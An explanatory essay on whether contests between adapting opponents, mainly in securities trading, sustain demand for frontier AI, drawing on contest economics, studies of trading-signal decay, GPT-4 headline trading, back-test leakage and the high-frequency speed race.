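# Do markets, cyber attack and fraud create permanent demand for the most capable AI?

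## Why contests between adapting opponents might never stop demanding better AI

An adversarial domain is a field in which the value of a capability depends on how it compares with that of an opponent who adapts. Securities trading, cyber security and fraud detection are the usual examples, and both sides now use artificial intelligence (AI) in all three. In most work, a buyer whose system already does the job has little reason to pay for a better one. If enough buyers reach that point, the companies that build the most capable systems run short of customers for them. But demand for the best AI might never run out in adversarial domains, because what counts as good enough there depends on the opponent.

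The argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. At present these are large language models, which can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject. A specialised model does one task, such as predicting prices or scoring card payments, and is often trained by the firm that uses it. Both kinds need compute, the chips and running time used to train and operate them. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, charge for much of their models' work by the token, a unit of text roughly the size of a short word. Some developers instead publish a model's trained parameters, so that anyone can download and run this "open-weight" model, paying only for the compute. A trading firm that uses specialised or open-weight models could therefore buy a great deal of compute without buying any tokens from a frontier developer.

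### Absolute and relative value

Suppose a company uses AI to transcribe its meetings. A model that gets one word in twenty wrong is a nuisance, but one that gets one word in a thousand wrong is probably good enough. The use has then reached saturation, the point at which a more capable model adds almost no value. Because nobody in the meetings is trying to become harder to transcribe, the company can stop upgrading and look for the cheapest model that does the work, quite possibly an open-weight one.

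Suppose a bank wants to catch forged loan applications. A filter that stops nearly all of this year's forgeries is worth a lot this year, but forgers can see which applications get through and change the ones that don't. With better tools, they may get as many forgeries through as before, even though the filter still catches the old ones as accurately as ever. The bank has to keep improving its filter just to keep its losses level. The filter's value depends on how well it works against current forgers, whereas a transcript is equally useful whatever software other people have.

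Many kinds of work combine contests with tasks for which AI can be good enough. A law firm can reach a point where it needs no better AI to summarise files for its own use, but when it argues a case, it faces another firm with the same tools. Roman Sheremeta (2018), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, lists litigation, lobbying and war among the activities economists model as contests, so the category extends well beyond trading and security.

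### Patterns that vanish when people find them

As an intern at the trading firm Jane Street, Eric Mannes learned that markets are "anti-inductive". Mannes, who now helps lead the firm's team handling outside data, recalled this in September 2026 on its podcast, Signals and Threads. Induction means inferring what will happen next from what has happened before. Physicists can rely on it because an effect does not go away when somebody discovers it. In finance, Mannes said, other people often discover the same pattern and trade on it until it is no longer profitable, so traders have to keep finding new ones.

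Ron Minsky, the podcast's host, explained that traders remove whatever is predictable from prices by trading on it, so what remains looks more and more like a random walk, a path whose next step nobody can guess from the earlier ones. That is why the firm's data contain so little signal and so much noise. Training a model is also difficult because, as Mannes pointed out, when a firm acts on its predictions, other people change their behaviour in ways that the training data did not show.

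The word "anti-inductive" seems to come from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Markets are Anti-Inductive*, a 2009 post on the forum LessWrong. Yudkowsky imagines a coin of unknown bias that has come up heads nine times in a row. A scientist would put the chance of another head at ten-elevenths, using Laplace's rule of succession, which divides the number of heads plus one by the number of flips plus two. Yudkowsky argues that in finance, if everyone else saw the same flips, the odds are probably back to fifty-fifty.

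Taken literally, Yudkowsky's coin example is wrong, because beliefs can't change how a coin lands, as a commenter under the post objected. But beliefs can change the price of a bet on the coin. If traders know that it lands heads about 91% of the time, a contract that pays $1 on heads will trade at about 91 cents, and anyone who buys at that price should expect no profit. Traders can still predict the coin as well as before, but they can no longer make money by doing so. Yudkowsky added a note saying that the coin was a humorous exaggeration and that heads stood for an above-market return.

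In another of the post's examples, the Dow, an index of American shares, once tended to fall on Fridays and rise on Mondays. A trader who knows this buys on Friday and sells on Monday, which raises Friday's price, lowers Monday's and narrows the gap between them. As more traders do the same, the gap closes. According to Yudkowsky, this happened once people had noticed the effect and published it.

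Another commenter argued that, like markets, any contest against opponents who learn is anti-inductive. Their example was antibiotics, which exploit a weakness in a bacterium and so make that weakness rarer. On this view, what matters is how fast each side learns relative to the other. But a third commenter pointed out that a pattern disappears only if somebody can profit from it. Two shares in Google, for example, keep moving together however many people know that they do.

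### Five premises

It is tempting to go straight from here to permanent demand for the best AI. The full argument needs more than that, and its parts can come apart:

Premise 1: Edges wear off because rivals respond. (An edge is an advantage over rivals that yields profit or protection while it lasts.)

Premise 2: Greater AI capability is what renews them.

Premise 3: The capability needed is that of frontier models, not specialised ones.

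Premise 4: The prize is large enough to matter to frontier developers. (The prize is the money or the avoided loss that the contestants compete for in a given period.)

Premise 5: No rule, physical limit or final victory ends the contest.

Conclusion: Adversarial domains will go on demanding the most capable AI after other uses have had enough of it.

What Mannes and Yudkowsky say about vanishing patterns supports the claim that edges wear off, but it does not show what renews them. A trading firm might get its next edge from a faster connection to the exchange, or from data that its rivals have not bought. Mannes's team has grown from one data engineer in 2023 to more than 20, and much of their work is finding out what a messy set of card transactions or company accounts really measures. Mannes also thinks better models have made good data more valuable, so more capable AI may well help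 renew edges even if it is not the scarce resource.

Trading also gives reason to doubt that the contest needs frontier models. Minsky distinguishes the neural networks that take part in Jane Street's trading from the language models that its staff use as tools, and Jane Street's *Exploring new frontiers in machine learning*, a recruitment page, describes the trading networks as the work of the firm's own team. In another episode of Signals and Threads, the researcher In Young Cho says the task is hard because there is little data, a lot of noise and frequent change in how the market behaves. Such data is very different from the text on which developers train language models.

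General-purpose models are also awkward for traders to test on past data, because their training text may already include what happened next. "The LLM knows what happened to Enron," as Mannes put it, so a test on old company filings can make a prediction method look far better than it is. Yet Mannes also finds language models very useful for extracting facts from documents and writing analysis code, so a frontier model could help to build a specialised one or supply data to it. Jane Street's $6 billion purchase of compute, which Blockworks reported in *Trading toward AGI*, is not enough to establish whether frontier developers gain anything.

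A contest between adapting opponents could end if a regulator bans the tactic they are competing over, or if one side gets so far ahead that the others give up. Opponents may also run out of room to improve, because the speed of light limits how fast anyone can trade and a piece of software may contain only so many flaws.

If any premise fails in a field, that field no longer supports the conclusion, though it may support a weaker one, such as lasting demand for compute. Six cases test the premises: the decay of trading signals, the race for speed in electronic trading, trading firms' purchases of computing power, simulated attacks on computer networks, the search for software flaws, and payment fraud together with forged voices, faces and documents.

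### What rivals spend on a contest

In 1980, Gordon Tullock published a model of how much contestants spend that is now standard in economics. He had in mind interest groups that lobby a government for some privilege, and economists call the gain from such a privilege a rent. *Rent-Seeking for a Risky Rent* (Onculer and Croson, 2005) restates the model for any number of players. Each player's chance of winning rises with their own spending and falls with everyone else's.

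In the simplest version, a rival who spends x while the others together spend Y wins the prize V with probability x/(x + Y). The rival's expected profit is therefore

V · x/(x + Y) − x.

It pays to spend more until one extra dollar raises the expected winnings by exactly one dollar, which happens when

V · Y/(x + Y)² = 1.

If there are n equal rivals and all of them reason this way, they all spend the same, so Y = (n − 1)x. Putting that into the condition gives

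x = V(n − 1)/n² for each rival, and V(n − 1)/n for all of them together.

The fraction (n − 1)/n is the rent dissipation, the share of the prize that contestants use up in competing for it. Each rival expects a profit of V/n². In trading, x/(x + Y) is more naturally read as a share of the profits than as the chance of taking them all, but the algebra is the same for rivals who care only about the average result. The figures below assume a prize of $10 billion a year.

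| Equal rivals | Each spends | All spend together | Each keeps as profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2.5 billion | $5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 5 | $1.6 billion | $8 billion | $0.4 billion |
| 10 | $0.9 billion | $9 billion | $0.1 billion |

Under the formula, each rival's chance of winning depends only on how much it spends relative to the others. If all five doubled their spending, nobody's chances would change and everyone would be poorer, but none of them can safely cut back alone.

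How much of the prize rivals spend competing for it depends on how decisive a small lead is. In the simplest model, a rival who outspends a single opponent two to one wins two times in three. If the odds depend instead on the square of each side's spending, the same rival wins four times in five. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) notes that, with an exponent of two or more, contestants use up the entire prize. *Search Contests* (2026) reaches a similar result in a setting closer to the hunt for trading signals or software flaws, where rivals pay for one attempt after another and the best finds win. They spend all the prize money above whatever last place pays, so if last place pays nothing, they spend the whole prize on searching.

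Inequality between rivals has the opposite effect. Sheremeta reports that weaker players cut back when they face a stronger one and that total effort falls, and laboratory experiments confirm this. If one of two rivals gets three times as much out of each dollar, the same algebra gives spending of $1.875 billion each, or $3.75 billion together instead of $5 billion. A big enough lead in AI could thus reduce spending on a contest, contrary to the argument for permanent demand.

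Some of this spending is useful. Minsky describes markets as slightly positive-sum because traders who compete to learn about the world push what they learn into prices, which other people can rely on.

### Recurring spending with a ceiling

The formula covers a single period. If the same prize is offered again next year and last year's advantage has worn off, the same rivals would spend the same amount again. Five rivals would together spend $8 billion a year on a $10 billion prize for as long as it kept returning. This is the sound core of the argument for permanent demand, but it depends on advantages wearing off. If they lasted forever, rivals would compete once and then stop.

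But the prize also caps spending, because contestants do better to stay out if they expect to spend more than they will get back. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) points out that in the classic model, the share of the prize that contestants spend does not depend on the prize's size. Total spending therefore rises only in proportion to the prize, however good the AI becomes. The share can grow with the prize, though, where each further unit of effort costs more than the last. Extra rivals add little spending once there are several, and going from five to ten raises the total by only $1 billion.

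People do not always keep their spending below the ceiling. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reviewed laboratory contests and found a median overspend of 72% compared with the theory. At that rate, the five rivals would spend nearly $14 billion on a $10 billion prize. Some players liked winning and spent effort even when the prize was worth nothing. It is doubtful that trading firms or banks behave like laboratory subjects, but they could plausibly spend more than the ceiling for a while during a boom. They could not do so year after year unless someone covered their losses.

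So demand can be permanent without growing. In a mature contest, spending on AI can keep rising only if the prize grows or if rivals shift money to AI from salaries, data and cables, and eventually they will have no more to shift. Cheaper AI does not change this. If the price of a token halves while the prize stays the same, rivals who spend their whole $8 billion on tokens get twice as many. They all have better tools, but their chances of winning are the same as before, and so is the revenue of the developers who sell the tokens.

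## How trading signals lose their value once others find them

Trading is the first test of how quickly an edge fades and how much of it lasts. Traders measure an edge as alpha, the return on an investment above what its risk would normally earn. Alpha comes from signals, which are pieces of information that help predict prices.

### Why some reward must remain

Rivals can't erode every edge completely. Grossman and Stiglitz argued this in their 1980 paper, *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*. If prices already reflected everything that anyone could find out, nobody who paid for research would earn the money back, because other traders could learn the same thing for free by looking at the price. But if everyone stopped doing research, prices would contain no information, and the first trader to start again would make a profit. Neither state can last, so markets settle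 in between, at what Grossman and Stiglitz call an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium".

In their model, traders can pay to learn part of a risky asset's return, and the rest is chance. Those who don't pay try to infer the knowable part from the price, but they can't do so perfectly because the amount of the asset on sale also varies at random. A high price may reflect good news or a small supply. As more traders pay, the price reveals more of what they know, and each has fewer uninformed traders to profit from. No more traders pay once the benefit of being informed has fallen to its cost.

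Rearranging the condition for this balance gives the share of the informed traders' knowledge that the price still hides:

hidden share = (e^(2rc) − 1)/q.

Here c is the cost of the information and r measures how much traders dislike risk. The quality of the information, q, is the variance of the knowable part of the return divided by the variance of the rest. If rc is 0.05 and q is 1, the price fails to reflect about 10.5% of what informed traders know. Halving the cost reduces this to about 5.1%. So AI that makes analysis cheaper should leave less to discover, but there will still be something to discover as long as some traders pay for information and others don't.

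Better information also makes prices more revealing, but it may raise or lower the number of traders who pay for it. Informed traders benefit from the improvement, but so do uninformed traders, who can infer more from the price for free. In the model, an improvement attracts buyers when the information is poor and drives some away when it is already good. As the information approaches perfection, the share of traders who pay for it falls towards zero. Better AI may therefore not always increase demand, though share prices are so noisy that real markets are probably far from this limit.

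### What happened to 97 published signals

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, measured how much of a trading signal's return remains after research describing it is published. They took 97 characteristics, such as a company's size or its shares' recent momentum, that 80 academic studies had linked to later share returns. For each characteristic, they built a portfolio that bought the fifth of shares with the best predicted returns and sold short the fifth with the worst. Selling short means borrowing shares and selling them, hoping to buy them back for less. They then compared each portfolio's returns in three periods, using data up to 2013.

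| Period | Average length | Average monthly return |
|---|---|---|
| The original study's sample | 323 months | 0.582% |
| After the sample, before publication | 56 months | 0.402% |
| After publication | 156 months | 0.264% |

Compared with each signal's own earlier record, returns were 26% lower before publication and 58% lower after it. These figures differ slightly from the plain averages.

McLean and Pontiff use the middle period, between the end of a study's data and its publication, to separate luck from competition. Researchers who test enough variables will find some that predicted returns by chance. Those patterns should stop working as soon as the study's data end, whether or not the study is published. The 26% fall in returns during this period therefore measures the effect of luck, but probably overstates it because some traders will have read the papers as drafts. The remaining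 32-point fall after publication is a low estimate of the effect of trading by people who had learned of the patterns. If the returns had merely compensated investors for taking risks, publication should have made no difference, since people who disliked those risks would still have avoided them.

Other evidence suggests that trading reduced the returns. After publication, trading in the shares in these portfolios increased, and short selling shifted further towards those that the signals predicted would do badly. Returns after publication were lower where the shares were cheap and easy to trade. Markets became more competitive over the same decades, as hedge funds grew and trading costs fell, but the drop is still 53% after McLean and Pontiff control for everything that affected all the signals in a given month. They acknowledge that publication is only a rough marker of when traders learn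 about a signal.

The decline was slow and uneven. Monthly returns in the first year after a study's data ended were about as high as before. They then fell by more than 0.2 percentage points and stayed there until two years after publication, when they fell again. The shortfall was about 0.43 points in the fourth year but only 0.21 in the fifth. McLean and Pontiff warn against reading much into the yearly figures, and they know of no theory about how long decay should take. They don't estimate how long an edge takes to lose half its value.

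On average, about 42% of the original return survived publication, and the data rule out a complete disappearance. This is roughly what Grossman and Stiglitz would predict, since traders will leave a mispricing alone if correcting it costs more than it earns. A private edge might last longer than a published one, because a trading firm keeps its signals secret and its rivals have to find them independently. The data end in 2013, so rivals were wearing down edges well before anyone could trade with a large language model.

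### Trading on headlines with GPT-4

The best study of language models themselves is *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (Lopez-Lira and Tang, 2023, last revised October 2025). Lopez-Lira and Tang gave OpenAI's GPT-4 about 159,000 headlines on 4,123 American companies, dated October 2021 to May 2024, and asked whether each was good or bad for the company's share price. The training data for the version they used ended in September 2021, so it could not have included what the shares did after each headline.

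For overnight news, a portfolio based on GPT-4's judgments of the first price reaction moved the right way on 93% of days. Nobody could have traded on that reaction, because prices had already jumped by the time the market opened. But prices kept drifting in the same direction during the day. A trader could have bought the shares with good news and sold short those with bad news at the opening, then closed both positions at the end of the day. This would have earned 0.34% a day before costs, enough to turn $1 into about $8 over the period.

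Trading costs matter a lot because the strategy replaces nearly all its holdings every day. If each purchase and resale costs 0.1% of the amount traded, a dollar invested still more than doubles, but at 0.2% the strategy is unprofitable. The drift was more than five times as strong in small companies as in others. Large orders in small companies' shares move the price, which limits how much anyone could make from the drift.

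More advanced models did better. The usual measure is the Sharpe ratio, which divides the average return above that of a safe asset by how much the return varies. GPT-4 had a ratio of 2.97, compared with 1.66 for GPT-3.5, while GPT-1, GPT-2 and Google's early model BERT had negative ratios. Lopez-Lira and Tang conclude that the ability emerges as models grow, but size can't fully explain the results, because DistilBART, a small compressed model, scored 1.26, against 0.97 for the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2.

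GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 in predicting the drift depended on the kind of news. It averaged about 0.05 percentage points a day, but rose to 0.14 points for reports of executives trading their own company's shares, which can be hard to interpret. For dividend announcements it was less than 0.01 points, which suggests GPT-3.5 was already good enough at interpreting them.

GPT-4 also beat simple specialised models that Lopez-Lira and Tang retrained every month on actual share returns. The best of these had a Sharpe ratio of 2.53 for overnight news. For news during trading hours, where it had only about a quarter as much training data, its ratio was 1.71, compared with GPT-4's 2.63. This partly supports the claim that contests require general-purpose frontier models, but the specialised models were basic, and a trading firm's own would presumably be much better.

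The returns then shrank. For overnight news, the Sharpe ratio fell from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. Over the same period, ChatGPT grew from no visits to more than 1.5 billion a month. Lopez-Lira and Tang call this suggestive evidence that investors were using language models to trade on the drift, and so reducing it.

Competition from other AI users doesn't fully fit the timing of the decline. More than half of the fall came between the end of 2021 and 2022, but OpenAI didn't launch ChatGPT until November 2022 or GPT-4 until March 2023. Asset managers started using generative AI more in 2022, which might explain part of the early drop, but the starting figure comes from a single quarter and could easily have been high by luck. The same version of GPT-4 also judged every headline, so its knowledge of the companies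 became more out of date over time. Competition is a plausible cause of the later decline, but the study can't establish it.

### Back-tests that remember the answers

Some trading advantages that AI seems to lose never existed. They appeared only in back-tests, which try a strategy on past data, and the language model's training data may have included what happened next, as in Mannes's Enron example.

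*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng et al., 2025) tested five published trading agents, which use a language model to decide what to buy and sell. All five ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. The study compared six months of 2021, which the training data covered, with six months of 2024, which it did not. The market rose 13% to 14% in both periods, but the agents' total returns were 50% to 72% lower in 2024, and their Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower.

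The two periods are three years apart, so genuine decay could have caused some of this. But Li and colleagues also tested what the models remembered by asking GPT-4o and two rival models 2,000 questions about past prices and market events. Average scores ranged from 85% to 93%, depending on the type of question. The researchers then gave the agents altered histories, for instance by removing an earnings report or replacing a share's prices with a random walk. Between 69% and 82% of the predictions stayed the same. An agent that was analysing its inputs should have changed its predictions more often.

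Michael Sury, who teaches finance at the University of Texas at Austin, saw the same thing in class. He recounts in *Keeping Humans in the Loop* that a group of students tested a strategy that predicted the chipmaker Nvidia's 2023 rise almost perfectly but failed just after the model's training cutoff.

None of this is alpha decay, because rivals did not cause it. A fund that mistakes it for alpha decay might buy a newer model to restore an edge it never had. That model's training text would cover more of the past, so its back-test could look just as good. Such mistakes could sustain spending on AI for a while, but not for as long as real profits would.

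### A half-life for alpha

Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, model how the spread of AI might shorten the life of a signal. Their central formula is

half-life = ln 2/(θ + δ),

where θ is the rate at which a signal fades without AI and δ is the extra decay that AI trading causes. They set θ at 0.012 a month, so without AI a signal has a half-life of ln 2/0.012, or about 58 months. They put the present half-life at 18 months. For that, θ and δ must add up to 0.0385, which makes δ about 0.027. AI trading would then be eroding signals more than twice as fast as everything else combined.

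The extra decay is δ = Nφρa/λ, where N is the number of institutions, φ is the share that use AI to make forecasts, ρ is how similar those forecasts are, a is how aggressively the institutions trade, and λ is how far an order moves the price. The formula represents crowding through ρ, because funds that train similar models on the same company filings and news reach the same conclusions, and their combined orders quickly remove the mispricing. Dividing by λ is odd, because one would expect a mispricing to close faster where orders move prices more, but Meng and Chen report that their main results also hold if λ is constant.

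The second mechanism is retraining. Once AI trading has narrowed a mispricing, new price data show a weaker link between the signal and later returns, so a model retrained on them will underestimate the original link. Its estimate is the link's original strength multiplied by θ/(θ + δ), which would be 31% with the values above.

New mispricings keep appearing because inexperienced investors make mistakes, index funds have to buy and sell on known dates, people sell losing shares at the end of the tax year, and the economy changes. Up to a certain level of AI adoption, these mispricings replace the ones traders remove, and signals keep their strength. Beyond that level, signals weaken, starting with the most crowded, and traders who abandon a signal that no longer works crowd into the remaining ones.

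Meng and Chen argue that this leads to an equilibrium in which institutions invest heavily in AI but the returns only just cover the cost, much like the contest model with many rivals. The spending continues because a firm that stops upgrading falls behind. The equilibrium exists only if managers are afraid enough of being out of step with their peers. The claim that institutions gain nothing also seems overstated, because the break-even condition applies to the institution that is only just willing to invest. Costs differ between institutions in the model, so those with cheaper AI should still come out ahead.

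The 18-month figure is an input to Meng and Chen's model, from which they calculate δ, so quoting it as a measurement would be a mistake. They credit the pre-AI figure of about five years to McLean and Pontiff, who did not estimate a half-life. The funds' returns and the growing similarity of their portfolios come from simulations that Meng and Chen tuned to resemble real data. They describe ways to test whether AI adoption causes decay, using changes in cloud computing prices and the release dates of language models, but they report no results from these tests and acknowledge that causation remains to be shown.

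They also misdescribe the shape of their own curve. The half-life is convex and falling, which they take to mean that each further adopter shortens it at an increasing rate. In fact, a curve of that kind gets flatter as it falls, so each further adopter shortens the half-life by less. Suppose that δ rises in proportion to adoption and reaches its present value at 70%, the share of institutions they assume now use AI:

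| Share of institutions using AI | Half-life of a signal |
|---|---|
| 0% | 58 months |
| 10% | 44 months |
| 30% | 30 months |
| 50% | 22 months |
| 70% | 18 months |
| 100% | 14 months |

When the first 10% of institutions adopt AI, a trading signal's half-life falls by 14 months, but a rise in adoption from 60% to 70% shortens it by only two months. If the model is right, most of the shortening has already happened.

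There is less evidence of crowding in real markets. Sury cites work that Lopez-Lira presented to European regulators in June 2025, in which trading agents built on similar language models reacted alike to similar market signals. Sury also notes that in the summer of 2025, funds that buy some shares and sell others short lost an estimated 4% in under two months while the broad market rose 8%. Those losses show what happens when many computer-driven funds hold the same positions, but not that language models caused the funds to hold them.

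### Renewing edges or using them up

Rivals wear down a trader's edge. McLean and Pontiff measured this for published signals, although the process took years and left a good part of the return in place. It is much less clear that better AI restores an edge. In Meng and Chen's model, none of the sources of new mispricings produces more of them because AI has improved. Better models would mainly affect who finds a mispricing first and how soon it disappears.

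A model that reads more cheaply or more accurately could add to the supply of signals by finding them in material that nobody had time to read. Sury's students use language models to score the tone and contradictions of hundreds of thousands of earnings calls. GPT-4's advantage on executives' share dealings came from news that was hard to interpret. Each such advance gives its first users an edge until others have a model that can do the same.

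After that, the scarce resource may not be the model. In *The Algorithmic Market Hypothesis*, a paper for the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, Simonian (2026) expects language models to erode advantages based on reading public documents. Private data, personal relationships and experienced judgement would keep their value or even become more valuable when combined with AI. Simonian also warns that cheap analysis produces more false discoveries. Grossman and Stiglitz's model leaves out this danger because the information its traders buy is always genuine. Sury similarly argues that when AI systems speed up research, more tests on the same data turn up more patterns that exist only by chance.

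Faster decay doesn't necessarily increase the total value of finding signals. In Meng and Chen's formula, cutting the half-life from 58 months to 18 means that a firm must find new signals about three times as often to keep the same number working, but each signal earns less than a third as much over its life. These effects cancel out, so although the firm will want tools that find signals faster, it can afford to spend no more on research than before.

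Researchers could test whether better models renew trading edges by running each new model on headlines published after its training cutoff and comparing its first-year returns with those of earlier models. If each model started about as profitable as the last, upgrading would be restoring returns lost to competitors. If each started less profitable, the models would be using up a limited supply of profitable signals. Lopez-Lira and Tang tracked a single version of GPT-4 over time, so the declining returns they found fit both possibilities.

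## The race for speed in electronic trading

A published trading signal loses part of its return as more people trade on it. In high-frequency trading, where computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, each firm also loses its advantage over time, but new opportunities to profit from being fastest seem to appear every day. Exchanges time-stamp trading activity so precisely that this is probably the best-measured technological race in any adversarial domain.

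### How a quote goes stale

The E-mini future, a contract on the S&P 500 index of American shares, trades on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers in Aurora, Illinois. SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, trades on exchanges in New Jersey. Their prices should move together, but the future's price usually moves first, and even at the speed of light, a signal takes about four milliseconds (thousandths of a second) to get from Aurora to New Jersey.

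Suppose a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell, is offering SPY shares in New Jersey for $112. The future then jumps by 2.5 index points, which makes each SPY share worth about 25 cents more, so the $112 offer is stale. When the news arrives, the market maker's computer sends a message to cancel the offer, while rival firms' computers send orders to buy at $112. The exchange handles messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If a rival's order arrives first, that rival buys each share for about 25 cents less than it is worth, and the other rivals get nothing.

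When public news leaves a market maker's offer underpriced, other firms race to buy before the market maker can cancel it. Traders call this sniping, and economists call it latency arbitrage, after the delay before a message arrives. The market maker usually loses the race. If ten firms are equally fast and one of them made the offer, the other nine all try to buy, and one of them beats the cancellation nine times in ten. The winner has no better information than the others, since all ten firms learned the same public fact at the same moment.

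### Why the prize returns every day

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) measured how long these gaps between the future and SPY lasted. The median fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, but the median profit stayed at about 0.08 index points, or $4 per futures contract. The number of opportunities rose and fell mainly with the market's volatility, since sharp price moves leave more quotes stale. Six years of investment had made firms much faster at capturing the profit without reducing the total available, which was about $75 million a year from this pair of securities.

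Sniping corrects a price only until the next jump. Budish and colleagues attribute the profit from sniping to exchange rules under which firms can trade at any instant and the exchange processes their messages one at a time. Under these rules some message always arrives first, even if only by a nanosecond (a billionth of a second). If every firm doubles its speed, the next jump in Chicago will still leave stale quotes in New Jersey, and one firm will still reach each of them first.

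Investors pay for the race. Because market makers expect to lose money to snipers, they widen the spread between the prices at which they buy and sell. Let h be half the spread, which is what each investor pays per share. Let a be the number of investors' trades in some period and b the number of price jumps. If every jump has the same size J, the spread in the model settles where

a · h = b · (J − h).

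The left side is what investors pay, and the right side is what the stale quotes are worth. If investors trade nine times for every 10-cent jump, h is 1 cent, so investors pay 9 cents per jump, which the fast firms share. More firms join until their total spending on speed equals what investors pay, so rent dissipation is 100%. Cheaper technology attracts more firms instead of lowering total spending.

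### Counting races in London

Ordinary market data omit orders that fail, so they don't show who lost these races. For *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) used about 2.2 billion messages that Britain's financial regulator obtained from the London Stock Exchange. The messages cover trading in the shares of 350 large companies over 43 days in 2015, and they include every rejected purchase and late cancellation. They define a race as at least two participants going after the same quote at almost the same time, where at least one succeeds and at least one fails.

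In the shares of the 100 largest companies, there were 537 races per company per day, or about one a minute. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). In about 4% of races, the winner's message reached the exchange after the first loser's and won only because of random delays inside the exchange's system. Races accounted for 22% of trading volume in these shares.

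The average race was worth only about £2, and about a fifth of races had lost money one second later. Six firms won 82% of the races and lost 87%, because they entered so many. They did about 80% of the trading against stale quotes but had posted only 42% of those quotes, so much of the money came from everyone else.

Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races cost investors 0.53 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the value traded outside races. Investors were paying a little over 3 basis points in spreads, so ending the races would make trading about 17% cheaper. The total cost is about £60 million a year in Britain and, by extrapolation, $5 billion a year in the world's stock markets. The global figure ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how close together two messages must be to count as a race. It is based on nine weeks of data from one exchange and leaves out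 futures, currencies and government bonds, where firms also race.

### Approaching the speed of light

In 2010, Spread Networks opened a nearly straight fibre-optic cable between Chicago and the New York area, at a reported cost of $300 million. According to WatersTechnology's *Spread Networks Lights Chicago-NY Link*, the round trip took 13.33 milliseconds, when a perfectly direct cable would need about 12.5. Light travels through glass at about two-thirds of its speed in air, so firms that wanted to go much faster had to give up cable, and they switched to microwave radio, which relays signals between towers in almost a straight line.

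*Information Transmission Between Financial Markets in Chicago and New York* (Laughlin, Aguirre and Grundfest, 2013) tracked this change by measuring how quickly share quotes in New Jersey responded to price moves in Chicago. It estimated that the new cable and microwave links cost more than $500 million, including five years of operation. *A Bird's Eye View of the World's Fastest Networks* (Bhattacherjee, Aqeel and colleagues, 2020) later reconstructed the microwave routes from government radio licences.

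| Link from Chicago to New Jersey | One-way time |
|---|---|
| Cables before Spread Networks | 7.25–7.95 milliseconds |
| Spread Networks' cable, 2010 | 6.65 milliseconds |
| Microwave networks, 2012 | 4.2–5.2 milliseconds |
| Fastest microwave network, 2013 | 4.00 milliseconds |
| Fastest microwave network, 2020 | 3.962 milliseconds |
| Limit set by the speed of light | 3.955 milliseconds |

The last three rows are for the route to one data centre, in Secaucus. By 2020, the fastest network there was less than 7 microseconds from the limit and only 0.4 microseconds ahead of the next, so the leader could not gain more than those 7 microseconds however much it spent. One former competitor, National Tower Company, had cancelled 71 licences and vanished. Webline Holdings stayed in business despite being 10 microseconds behind the leader, which Bhattacherjee and colleagues tentatively attribute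 to reliability. Its network had more alternative links to use when rain disrupted the signal.

Once there was little time left to save on the long route, firms competed over the last few hundred metres. *Just how fast?* (MacKenzie, 2019) describes how an affiliate of the trading firm Jump paid $14 million for a field beside the Chicago exchange's data centre. An antenna there saved about a microsecond of travel through cable. Its two remaining rivals built their own antennas nearby, and then the data centre's owner put up an even closer tower inside the grounds. Firms also sped up their computers. The fastest response to a market signal took 5 microseconds when MacKenzie first asked in 2011, and 84 nanoseconds in 2018, according to data from the German exchange Eurex.

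Firms renewed these advantages with towers, land and faster electronics, not with more capable AI. A better general-purpose model would not have helped them receive a signal sooner. For pure speed, the argument for permanent demand therefore fails at its second premise.

### Less revenue and fewer firms

The consultancy Tabb estimated that high-frequency firms' revenue from trading US shares fell from $7.2 billion in 2009 to $1.1 billion in 2016, according to Business Insider's *The fastest traders on Wall Street are in trouble*. An article reposted by the broker Rosenblatt gives Tabb's 2017 forecast as less than $1 billion. Both articles attribute the fall to calm markets and rising costs, and exchanges had been charging more for data and technology. The size of the fall is uncertain because Laughlin and colleagues found other estimates for 2009 as high as $25 billion.

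Tabb's figures are hard to reconcile with the estimate that races are worth $5 billion worldwide. Races in London cost 0.42 basis points of the total value traded. At that rate, races on US exchanges, where about $50 trillion of shares change hands each year, would be worth about $2.1 billion a year. That is more than twice what Tabb expected high-frequency firms to take in from all their trading in US shares in 2017. Either the London rate is too high for calm American markets, or Tabb missed part of the revenue.

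Many firms sold their businesses. In 2017, Virtu agreed to buy its rival KCG for $1.4 billion, and Quantlab agreed to buy a high-speed business from Teza for $20–30 million, as The Trade's *HFT* reported. CAIA, an association of investment analysts, cites a *Financial Times* estimate that Virtu and Citadel together came to account for about 40% of daily US trading. MacKenzie counted 17 microwave links built between Chicago and New Jersey since 2010, but only three firms still competing by 2019.

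The race continues despite lower revenue. Stale quotes appear whenever prices jump, so the race is worth more when markets are volatile. When the pandemic unsettled markets in 2020, the estimate from Aquilina and colleagues rose to $7 billion. MacKenzie discussed the race on the podcast Odd Lots in March 2026. According to the episode's summary, the price gaps behind it are still worth single-digit billions of dollars a year, and firms have to keep up even though further speed brings them less and less.

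### From reacting to predicting

A firm can't receive news from Chicago faster than light, but it can try to predict the news before it arrives. Laughlin and colleagues found that by 2012, some quotes in New Jersey were moving in step with Chicago prices sooner than any signal could have made the trip. Algorithms may have been predicting the next move in Chicago futures, or firms may have been sending orders in both places at a prearranged instant, which would look the same in the data.

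Prediction takes time, though. Blockworks reported that Minsky of Jane Street said some of the firm's strategies have to respond in under 100 nanoseconds, and an advanced language model might be a million times slower. Marc Khoury of the trading firm Hudson River Trading says such models are good at predicting prices one minute ahead but too slow to make money from it. A larger model usually predicts better but takes longer to answer, and Khoury's job is largely to find the best compromise. Better chips let firms run a larger model in the same time, which is one reason they now spend so much on computing power.

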